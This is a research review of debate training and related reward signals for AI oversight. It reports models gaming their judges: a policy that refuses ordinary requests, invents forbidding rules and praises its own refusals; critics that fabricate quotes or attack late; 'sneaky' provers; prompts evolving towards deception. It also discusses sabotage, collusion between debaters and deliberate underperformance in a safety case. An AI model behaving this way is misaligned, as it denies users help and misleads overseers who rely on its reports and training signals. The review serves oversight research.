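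It would not fully prevent a back-stab, either. A critic could still agree at first and raise its attack in the final statement, where the proposer cannot answer it. To prevent this, the judge would have to ignore any objection first raised there, including real errors the critic found late. Giving the proposer the last word is also risky, because proposers in the runs with a weakened judge used capital letters and accusations in their rebuttals.

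Letting the critic agree means it no longer has to attack right answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, this improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings without any training. In training, the reward has to make honest agreement worthwhile without giving the critic a reason to stop looking for mistakes. Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right would do this, but it requires an answer key, and the convincing experiment suggests that the critic would learn slowly even then.

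A stronger judge can check an accusation instead of reacting to its tone. But the Qwen judge was as capable as the untrained debaters and still came to reject more correct solutions. Debate with this judge also showed no visible advantage over a lone judge, so on easy problems a judge that can withstand the critic may not need the critic. Stronger judges also cost more to run.

Developers could combine these remedies. Kenton and colleagues also suggest trying new rules in the judge's prompt, although the existing prompt already warned the judge about persuasive language and unfair criticism. The Qwen researchers worry that each patch may lead to a subtler form of the same problem. No experiment has yet tested a combination for long enough to find out.

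### Warning signs

Some of these signs are visible in the transcripts, while others require a set of questions with known answers.

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The judge rejects more right answers while the proposer's accuracy rises | Bluffs are working, but right answers still have an advantage |
| The judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate | The reward has almost stopped teaching correctness |
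| Critiques grow longer and the critic wins nearly every debate | The critic may be exploiting the judge's preference for length |
| The critic agrees at first and attacks in its last turn | It is exploiting the last word |
| Critiques quote text that is not in the solution | The critic is fabricating evidence, and the judge is not checking it |
| The trained model invents errors when asked for an honest review | Habits from the critic's role may have carried over |

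## Other training signals for the same tasks

A developer who wants to avoid bluffing critics can produce a reward in several other ways. Some methods keep the judge but are meant to make it harder to fool. Others reward the model for matching a known answer, or the answer that several copies of the model agree on. Few studies have compared these directly with debate training, so the comparison is based mostly on what each signal rewards and how models have exploited it.

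### Judges that reason before scoring

One option is to let the judge think at length before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general chatbot requests, most of which have no answer key.

To detect hacking without an answer key, the researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scored answers to predict the large judge's scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, having been trained to imitate the large judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold-standard judge to grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new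 prompts.

Every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately learned to hack that judge. Its reward climbed towards the maximum while its gold-standard score eventually fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose along with reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

That late jump came from a trick that earned high scores from the gold-standard judge, not from better answers. The researchers read roughly 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule forbidding each one, and added a note approving its own refusal. The judge still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the trick.

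The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an AI model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives the scores of two Llama policies and, for comparison, Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, judge scored one answer at a time | 89.6% | 39.1% |
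| Llama policy, judge compared two answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The second policy made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them. Both policies had learned to manipulate, because a model can attach invented rules and praise for itself to any answer, good or bad. A developer who trusted the gold-standard judge or the benchmark would have concluded that the training had worked.

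The results also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal. One 14-billion-parameter judge scored answers without reasoning first, but used a list of criteria that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt. Its agreement with the gold-standard scores was 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 89.3 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet the gold-standard judge's scores fell for policies trained against the first judge and rose for those trained against the reasoning judge.

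The small reasoning judges had probably learned the large judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so whatever fooled one also fooled the other. Reasoning judges trained only on the scores, and not on the reasoning, led to ordinary hacking, which supports this explanation. Longer reasoning helped by the study's own measure. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to more hacking than those that wrote 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 led to the highest gold-standard scores. But the highest scores went to deceptive outputs, so it is hard to call this an improvement.

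Liu and colleagues did not include a critic. In the nearest comparison, the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, the lone judge also reasoned at length, and the policy still learned to fool it with forged reviews. A critic in Liu and colleagues' setup could have told the judge that the user's request was harmless and had gone unanswered, which is easy to check. Nobody has tested whether that would have been enough, and the critic could have invented rules of its own.

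### Training a verifier on deliberate deception

Another approach trains the judge continually on attempts to deceive it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems at OpenAI. Their main aim was legibility, meaning solutions that a person can easily check. The game has a small judge, called the verifier, and a larger model, called the prover, that plays two roles:

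1. The verifier learns from labelled solutions to give right ones higher scores than wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against that verifier. When its prompt tells it to be "helpful", it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. When its prompt tells it to be "sneaky", it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the newest solutions from both roles, and the next round begins.

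The reward compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the verifier's score *V* is above their average, the reward is

r = c · h · (V − mean V)

where *c* is +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and *h* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A right solution that scores 2 points above the average therefore earns 2 in the helpful role and loses 2 in the sneaky role. Any solution at or below the average gets −1.

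This method targets manipulation quite directly. If a confident tone persuades the verifier, the sneaky prover will use it for wrong answers, and the next verifier will learn that a confident tone is no sign of correctness. Only features that are hard to fake should remain useful as signs of correctness. However, the method needs correct labels both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. On a task with no answer key, nobody could check whether the prover had played its role.

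Across rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. After the prover was trained on correctness alone, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on them, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, and the helpful prover's were right more often.

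The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Some of it may come from having one model play both the helpful and sneaky roles, since the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the sneaky role grew stronger. Debate training carries the same risk when the debaters share weights.

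The game was also sensitive to the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers had not tuned the settings for each size, so these limits are approximate.

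In a variant without roles, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, and the next verifier then learned from the results. Verifiers generally became harder to fool, but in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, human judges did no better on the solutions. This variant still needs labels for the verifier.

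Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator earns reward only if it keeps the solver's final answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing, so this method needs labels too.

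| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all the loss in accuracy, but the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. In the ordinary game, the prover had to write its checkable solution without private reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have lowered its accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator's explanation may also have little to do with how the solver reached its answer, because only the final answer has to match.

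Kirchner and colleagues compare their game to a one-turn debate between a helpful and a sneaky debater, but their verifier reads one solution at a time. That makes the game closer to consultancy, which helped judges less than debate did in the reading experiments. No study has trained the same model with both methods.

### Agreement among copies

Copies of a model can also discuss a question without a judge. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* by Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), several copies answer the same question. If they disagree, each copy says why its own answer might be wrong, points out a flaw in the reasoning of two others, and may then change its answer. This continues until they all agree or five rounds have passed, when a majority vote decides. The researchers then train a single model by reinforcement learning to give the group's answer without any discussion. The reward is

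r = 2 · [the answer matches the group's] + 0.5 · [the format is right] + 0.5 · exp(−length / 120)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, and length is measured in tokens. No labels are involved, so a mistake that most copies share becomes the target. A correctly formatted answer of 120 tokens earns about 2.68 if it agrees with the group and 0.68 if it doesn't, whichever of them is right.

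A majority vote helps only where the model is already right more often than not. If three copies answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. With a 40% chance each, that falls to 35%. Discussion can improve on a vote if a copy with a good argument persuades the others, but it can also spread errors. With a simpler prompt, copies often dropped a right answer in favour of another copy's confident wrong one. This happened in 28% of discussions among three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

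In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, one round of training raised the accuracy of all six models on GSM-Plus, a difficult set of arithmetic word problems, by an average of 8.92 points. Results on other tests were less consistent, and one 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.35 points on the easier GSM8K problems. Further rounds added little, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy in the second round. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals and with the discussions themselves, but they did not train a model on a plain majority vote of independent answers, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed.

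In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to doubt that discussion among copies of a model improves accuracy. In their analysis, each copy has some probability of answering correctly and adjusts it after reading the others' responses. If the copies start out equally accurate, discussion alone leaves that probability unchanged on average, and any gain comes from the vote. Accuracy rises during the discussion only if the copies can tell good reasoning from bad.

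Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning uses an answer key to train a model to solve mathematics problems, both from scratch and after reading its own earlier solutions. The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers then pick one solution with the most common final answer and one with the second most common, and the model reads both and answers again. Every response in both rounds earns +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

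The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the same answer key, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Test | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no discussion | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Majority of five copies, no discussion | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Majority of five copies after one discussion | 53.6% | 61.6% |

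The ordinary model gained nothing from discussion, as the theory predicts for copies that can't judge each other's reasoning. The self-debate model gained 4.9 points. It also improved at answering alone, although part of that improvement may come from its training, which generated twice as many responses for each problem.

Despite their names, neither method provides much evidence about whether debate discourages manipulation. A model's reward depends only on whether its final answer matches the group's or the answer key, so it has no incentive to flatter or browbeat a judge, and its training doesn't show whether an opponent would stop it from doing so. Some copies did give in to confident wrong answers, so models can mislead each other without being rewarded for it.

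### Persuasion and truth as objectives

If some questions have labels, a developer could reward debaters for helping the judge reach the correct answer instead of for winning. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared these two objectives on QuALITY, assigning each debater an answer and hiding the story from the judge. They used an evolutionary algorithm called DebateQD to improve the model's prompts, without changing its weights.

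The researchers began with 35 short prompts containing instructions on how to argue, five in each of seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in a tournament, the researchers removed the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. (In one family of deliberately bad prompts, they removed the better half.) After 20 generations, they kept the 15 highest-rated prompts.

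The persuasion objective rated each prompt by how often it won, and each prompt had to defend the right and the wrong answer equally often. The truth objective rated prompts in teams of two, by how often the judge chose the right answer after the two debated. Only the truth objective used labels during the evolution.

The main measure was the generalisation gap, the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus its accuracy on new ones. Reedi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three model sizes and 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions in each set. The table gives results for the smallest and largest sets.

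| Model size | Gap with 3 questions, persuasion | Gap with 3 questions, truth | Gap with 100 questions, persuasion | Gap with 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.3 points | 11.7 points | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 32 billion | 1.5 points | 3.3 points | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| 72 billion | −7.1 points | 2.6 points | −0.4 points | 2.8 points |

The gap was lower for persuasion in 10 of the 12 combinations, which the researchers take as evidence that competition produces more transferable reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the truth objective selects the prompts that did best on the labelled questions, and some of them did well by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. The persuasion objective doesn't use the labels, so it cannot overfit to them. A large negative gap may only mean that the three new questions were easier.

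Accuracy on the new questions matters more, and the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts on it, which is useful for tasks without labels. In one run, a prompt's rating also correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions when two copies of the model debated with that prompt. But the correlation included the deliberately bad prompts, which would raise it even if ratings were only weakly related to accuracy among the other prompts.

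The prompts are less encouraging. In one run with the smallest model, rationality prompts led for most of the evolution, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The deception prompts had evolved from instructions such as "You lie" into advice to pose as the leading authority and to stress an overwhelming consensus. A debater can use both tactics whether its answer is right or wrong. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, since it can encourage deception.

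The experiment therefore supports a claim about judges' verdicts, at least when debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. Like the earlier reading experiments, it does not test whether the model's own answers improve. Training the weights could also increase deception further, since it was still rising when the evolution stopped.

### Debate verdicts as fine-tuning labels

*Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) comes closer to debate training. Two expert models answer a question and debate only if they disagree, so each defends its own answer. A weaker, "blind" model then picks the winner based on their arguments. The researchers use its judgments to fine-tune the experts without needing correct labels. Across six tasks, including some in several languages and some with images, debate outperformed a single expert.

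The experts argue only for what they believe, so the method avoids training them to defend assigned falsehoods. But it cannot correct a mistake that both experts make. If they agree on the right answer to 60 of 100 questions, agree on a wrong answer to 20, and disagree on the other 20, even a perfect judge could raise the number of right answers to at most 80.

If the verdicts come from a fixed batch of debates, the experts have fewer chances to find the judge's weaknesses than in reinforcement learning, where they can try thousands of new arguments on it. That could make the method safer, but it would also limit how much the experts can improve. The comparison with a single expert doesn't show whether debate verdicts make better training labels than verdicts on the same answers from a judge working without a debate.

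### The signals side by side

The last column of the table covers only experiments that trained models with both debate and the other signal.

| Signal | What the model learns from | Correct labels needed? | Main weakness | Direct comparison with debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Yes | Solutions can become hard to check | Key reached higher accuracy in mathematics |
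| Lone judge | The judge's approval | No | Forged reviews and an authoritative tone | Debate reached higher accuracy in mathematics |
| Pairwise comparison | The judge's preference between two answers | No | Hacking began sooner than with a lone judge | Indirect, through the lone judge |
| Consultancy | Persuading the judge of an assigned answer | No | Wrong answers became as much more convincing as right ones | Debate gave more accurate verdicts on reading questions |
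| Fine-tuned reasoning judge | The judge's score | No, but needs a stronger judge's scores | Deceptive outputs that also fool other judges | **None** |
| Prover-verifier game | Convincing a verifier with a right answer | Yes | Lower accuracy than with an answer key | **None** |
| Agreement among copies | Matching the group's answer | No | Shared mistakes | **None** |
| Self-debate with an answer key | Being right before and after reading two attempts | Yes | Useful only where a key exists | **None** |
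| Truth objective for debate prompts | Helping the judge choose the right answer | Yes | Overfitting to a few labelled questions | **None** (the study changed only prompts) |
| Debate verdicts as labels | Fine-tuning on the judge's verdicts | No | Mistakes that both experts share | **None** |

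## Running and checking debate training without an answer key

Researchers could check debate training against an answer key in the mathematics runs, but debate is meant for tasks that have none. Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which people cannot grade well if they don't understand the science. Nobody has shown that debate training improves such reports, and Kenton and colleagues call this the most critical question their results leave open. A developer who tries it will need another way to notice when training goes wrong.

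### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

A judge can often redo a calculation that two debaters disagree about, but has no such check when they disagree about whether a report weighs its evidence fairly. Kenton and colleagues say that subjective tasks lack an "objective truth anchor", so a judge has more trouble telling a sound argument from a plausible or flattering one.

Flaws in a report are also matters of degree. Suppose a report cites twelve studies and concludes that free school breakfasts improve attendance. The critic objects that three of the studies were very small and that the report missed a thirteenth. Both objections are true, but the conclusion may still be right. An error in a proof is usually enough to reject it, but every long report has real weaknesses, so a critic can win by exaggerating how much they matter. The judge can't catch this by checking the critic's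 facts, because they are correct. Criticism may then hurt good reports nearly as much as bad ones, so being right earns little extra reward.

A debate that narrows to one step has two further problems here. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suspect that judgements about what research to pursue will often be hard to defend step by step. They also warn that a false conclusion can pass if a term changes meaning between subclaims. In the breakfast report, "regular attendance" might mean four days a week in one subclaim and five in another, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

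The standard for an essay or a policy recommendation, unlike that for a sum, includes the judge's opinion, so it is hard to tell a good argument from one that suits the judge's taste. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments tended to take the judge's side without being trained to.

Most fuzzy tasks have some parts a judge can check. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that alters the tests so that its program passes. People may disagree about whether the program is easy to maintain, but the critic can show the judge the altered test. It can do the same with an invented citation. Debate training therefore seems most likely to help where the worst faults leave specific evidence the critic can point to.

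Designers can also replace a vague question with narrower ones. Buhl and colleagues would ask whether a research paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative about the original question, rather than whether it is good. They concede that a paper could pass both tests and still mislead readers using only true statements.

### How to monitor a run

In the lone-judge runs, the training reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. A developer therefore needs to measure progress in ways that do not depend on the training judge.

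The most direct check is a probe set, a few hundred questions with known answers that the developer keeps out of training and asks at regular intervals. They could be questions that experts have recently settled, or questions about documents in which staff have planted errors. Because hacks tend to work on questions of every kind, even a small probe set might well expose one that the policy learned on other questions.

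It will miss small changes, though. With 200 probes and an accuracy of about 60%, the margin of error is roughly 7 points, too wide to detect the 2-point advantage that debate had over a lone judge. The probes also have to resemble the real task. Buhl and colleagues warn that judges who do well on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may do worse on other questions.

For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. This judge would take no part in training, and the policy and the training judge would be smaller models. If the stronger judge's scores fall while reward rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the developer learns less, because one trick can fool both judges, as invented rules did in Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments. A company training its most capable model has no stronger judge to use,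 though it could give a weaker one more time and access to the sources.

Another check is to have a judge from a different model family read the same debates. Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation that the policy and judge in the mathematics runs had similar architectures and training data. Such models may share blind spots. We have little evidence on how much a second family would help. The invented rules in Liu and colleagues' study also fooled GPT-4.1, but that model and the gold-standard judge both come from OpenAI. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Their disagreements are more useful because the developer can use them to choose which debates to read first.

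People should then read some of the transcripts, which is how researchers discovered the back-stabbing critics in the Qwen runs. A random sample of 100 transcripts will almost certainly include a tactic that appears in 5% of them, but it has about a 60% chance of missing one that appears in 0.5%. Auditors should therefore also read debates where the reward has jumped or the judges disagree. Wen and colleagues found that readers in a hurry are easy to fool, so auditors should open the cited page or run the program instead of judging whether the answer sounds right.

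After training, the developer still has to test the deployed model for manipulation. Kenton and colleagues leave debate's effects on sycophancy, persuasion and deception to future work, so a developer cannot assume that more accurate answers are also less manipulative. Three tests would cover much of the ground:

- **Changing the user.** Ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions, and count how often the model's conclusion changes to match.
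- **Reversing the conclusion.** Rewrite an answer to reach the opposite conclusion, changing as little else as possible, and show each version to a different judge with access to the sources. If both versions win approval equally often, the evidence was not what persuaded the judges.
- **Asking for an honest review.** Count the errors that the model invents in correct work, in case the critic's habits have carried over.

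The original model and one trained with a lone judge should take the same tests for comparison.

### An example of reward rising while accuracy falls

Suppose a developer uses debate to train a model that reviews medical research. Each question asks whether the evidence shows that a treatment works, and the model answers yes or no with a report. The developer has 20,000 questions without known answers and a probe set of 200 whose answers come from large recent trials. These trials ended too late to appear in the model's earlier training data. The numbers below are invented.

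| Training step | Answers the judge accepted, out of 200 | Right answers, out of 200 | Wrong answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 of 100 |
| 100 | 114 | 120 | 24 of 80 |
| 200 | 131 | 128 | 29 of 72 |
| 300 | 151 | 116 | 52 of 84 |
| 400 | 165 | 104 | 73 of 96 |

Up to step 200, the judge accepts more answers and more answers are right. By step 300, the judge accepts still more, but 12 fewer answers are right. That drop could be chance. The rise in wrong answers accepted, from 29 of 72 to 52 of 84, is much harder to explain by chance, so the developer stops the run here. The last row shows what would have happened if the run had continued. Without the probes, the developer would have seen only that the judge was accepting more answers.

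A second judge, from another company, accepts 31 of the 52 wrong answers, and auditors start with the 21 it rejects. They find that the reports now contain a long section on their own limitations, which lists old references and rounded figures. When the critic raises a serious problem, such as a trial that lost a third of its patients, the judge replies that the report already disclosed its limits. Everything in the section is true, but it would fit a report with the opposite conclusion just as well, so it is a form of manipulation.

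The developer goes back to the model from step 200, tells the judge to check whether the report's limitations include the one the critic raised, and restarts training. This may work, or the policy may learn another trick. The probes are now a slightly less independent test, because the developer has used them to choose a version of the model and to change the rules. The developer would be wise to keep another hundred questions unused until the end.

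### What people do when an AI is the judge

In the research programme that Bowman described in 2023, a human judge answers the question with the debaters' help. Long tasks make this impractical for training. Kenton and colleagues instead see a role for human judgement in writing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules. For example, someone has to decide how serious an omission must be before a report fails, and that decision then goes into the judge's prompt and applies to every report.

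People also supply examples of good judgement. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, the AI judge simulates human verdicts. It can go wrong because people are mistaken or because it imitates them badly. The main danger is a consistent bias, such as favouring confident prose. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for such biases in trial debates, giving human judges better tools, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They expect good human judgements to be among the hardest things to obtain.

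### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues also ask what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

The hypothetical system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and send back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, for example through false results. The case excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it does not cover the fuzziest tasks.

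The argument has four parts:

1. **The model plays the debate game well.** Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. **Playing well means being right most of the time.** Near that equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. **The model stays that way in use.** Training continues during deployment and keeps the share of mistakes below a slightly higher limit, ε.
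4. **The remaining mistakes are tolerable.** At that rate, they cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the second part, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and asks the judge about each. They assume this process would nearly always find the truth, but it would take far too much work to run. A debate between good players follows just one path through the same arguments. Its result is evidence of what the full process would find, much as a single game of Go is evidence of who plays better.

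Such a debate only approximates the full process, because real training never reaches an exact equilibrium. The full process can also be wrong, for instance if the judge has a consistent bias. The case therefore puts an upper limit on how often the model is wrong, but it cannot rule out mistakes or identify which answers are wrong. Buhl and colleagues respond by treating each mistake as if a capable adversary had chosen it.

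A limit on the average error rate is not enough by itself to rule out sabotage. Suppose the research copy takes 1,000 actions per run and gets at most 1% of them wrong on average, or 10 per run, while successful sabotage would take 40 bad actions. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of 40 in one run would be less than one in a trillion. But a model attempting sabotage could make no mistakes in three runs out of four and take 40 bad actions in the fourth, and its average would still be 1%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to build on another, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

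Training has to continue because a deployed model meets new kinds of questions, and may also have behaved well in training only because it was being trained. Debates therefore go on evaluating every answer and action, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals. This is a larger commitment than the plan of Kenton and colleagues, who drop the critic after training. The total harm, compared with a perfectly aligned system, then grows at most in proportion to

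ρ · k · √T + ρ · ε′ · T

Here ρ is the most harm that a single decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between updates, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The first term is the harm done while the model adapts to new situations, and the second is the harm from mistakes that debate training never removes. Quadrupling *T* doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Both terms stay small only if ρ is small, so Buhl and colleagues limit the case to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to do serious harm.

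The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass three in a row once in a thousand attempts. But repeating the debate would hardly help if the paper exploited a bias that the judge has every time.

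| What the case assumes | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Training can find a near-equilibrium | Researchers can see when progress slows, but have no proof that ordinary training gets there |
| The rules favour correct answers, even against obfuscated arguments | Proofs for prover-estimator debate, if the arguments are stable |
| The judge has no large, consistent bias | Trial debates with known answers, which may not carry over |
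| Both debaters try to win | The reward favours it, but a model may have other aims |
| The model does not deliberately underperform | Early ideas for detecting it |
| A few bad actions cannot do serious harm | An offline data centre, resets and checks on the finished paper |

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers manipulation only partly, because they define honesty as giving correct answers, and a correct answer can still be manipulative. The copy that talks to researchers would need a separate safety case covering persuasion and blackmail.

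### Collusion and deliberate underperformance

Debaters collude when they help each other instead of competing, for example when a critic keeps quiet about an error because it shares the proposer's aims. The judge then hears both sides agree on something false. Kenton and colleagues say that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude. They rely on starting debate training early, with models that do not yet collude. A critic that lets an error pass loses reward it could have won, so training should push it back towards competing. After this training, the developer can also run full debates on some of the model's deployed answers as an extra check. Using debate for the first time on a model that the developer already distrusts would be riskier.

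A model could also underperform by never trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so the strategy would never become more common. This is hard to notice because progress levels off just as it does when a model has nothing left to learn.

Buhl and colleagues consider this a major gap in their case and offer several ideas for closing it. One is to freeze the proposer and continue training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably already playing close to its best. This test assumes that the critic isn't holding back too. Another idea is to use the best of many samples from a trusted model as the minimum the trained model should achieve. They expect a real guarantee to need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

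An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define or detect scheming, because the developer only has to show that the model is not passing up much reward. But that is reassuring only if the judge is reliable, since a model that tries everything against a faulty judge will also find more ways to fool it.

### Irving and Yudkowsky on superintelligence

The safety case covers a model that is only slightly better than people. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much more capable systems for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving helped invent debate training, co-wrote the safety case, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. Yudkowsky has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction.

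Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky's first was that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement, although neither thinks there is good reason to trust today's methods.

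An earlier essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote helps explain his pessimism. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that we should expect building it with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They also stress how quickly AI can overtake people. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

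For debate training, this suggests that reassuring results could go out of date very quickly. Developers would have tested their judges, probes and audits on weaker models, and might have little time to react when a new model could defeat all of them. Even an accurate reward might not be enough, because a model can earn it during training without adopting the goals its developers intended.

Irving grants much of this. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that no current method of supervising increasingly capable models is certain to work at scale, and that AI companies should already have slowed down. He also noted that models can argue for only a few turns before their reasoning breaks down, whereas people can continue for hours. Current experiments therefore do not show how superintelligent debaters would behave.

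But he thinks researchers can study some of the obstacles in advance. They can model a superintelligent debater mathematically and try to prove which training methods would work on it, or design small experiments that reproduce a single obstacle. They could then show AI companies which methods fail and which look worth scaling up. Irving described this as a way to "buy the future", and hopes it will complement the companies' own research, which relies mainly on their most capable current models.

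Obfuscated arguments are a good example of what Irving means, because researchers found the problem in debates between people, before language models could debate usefully. Yet he said in the interview that there is still no good solution, some six years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem. This supports his view that researchers can find obstacles early, but it also gives Yudkowsky some reason to doubt that they will overcome them in time.
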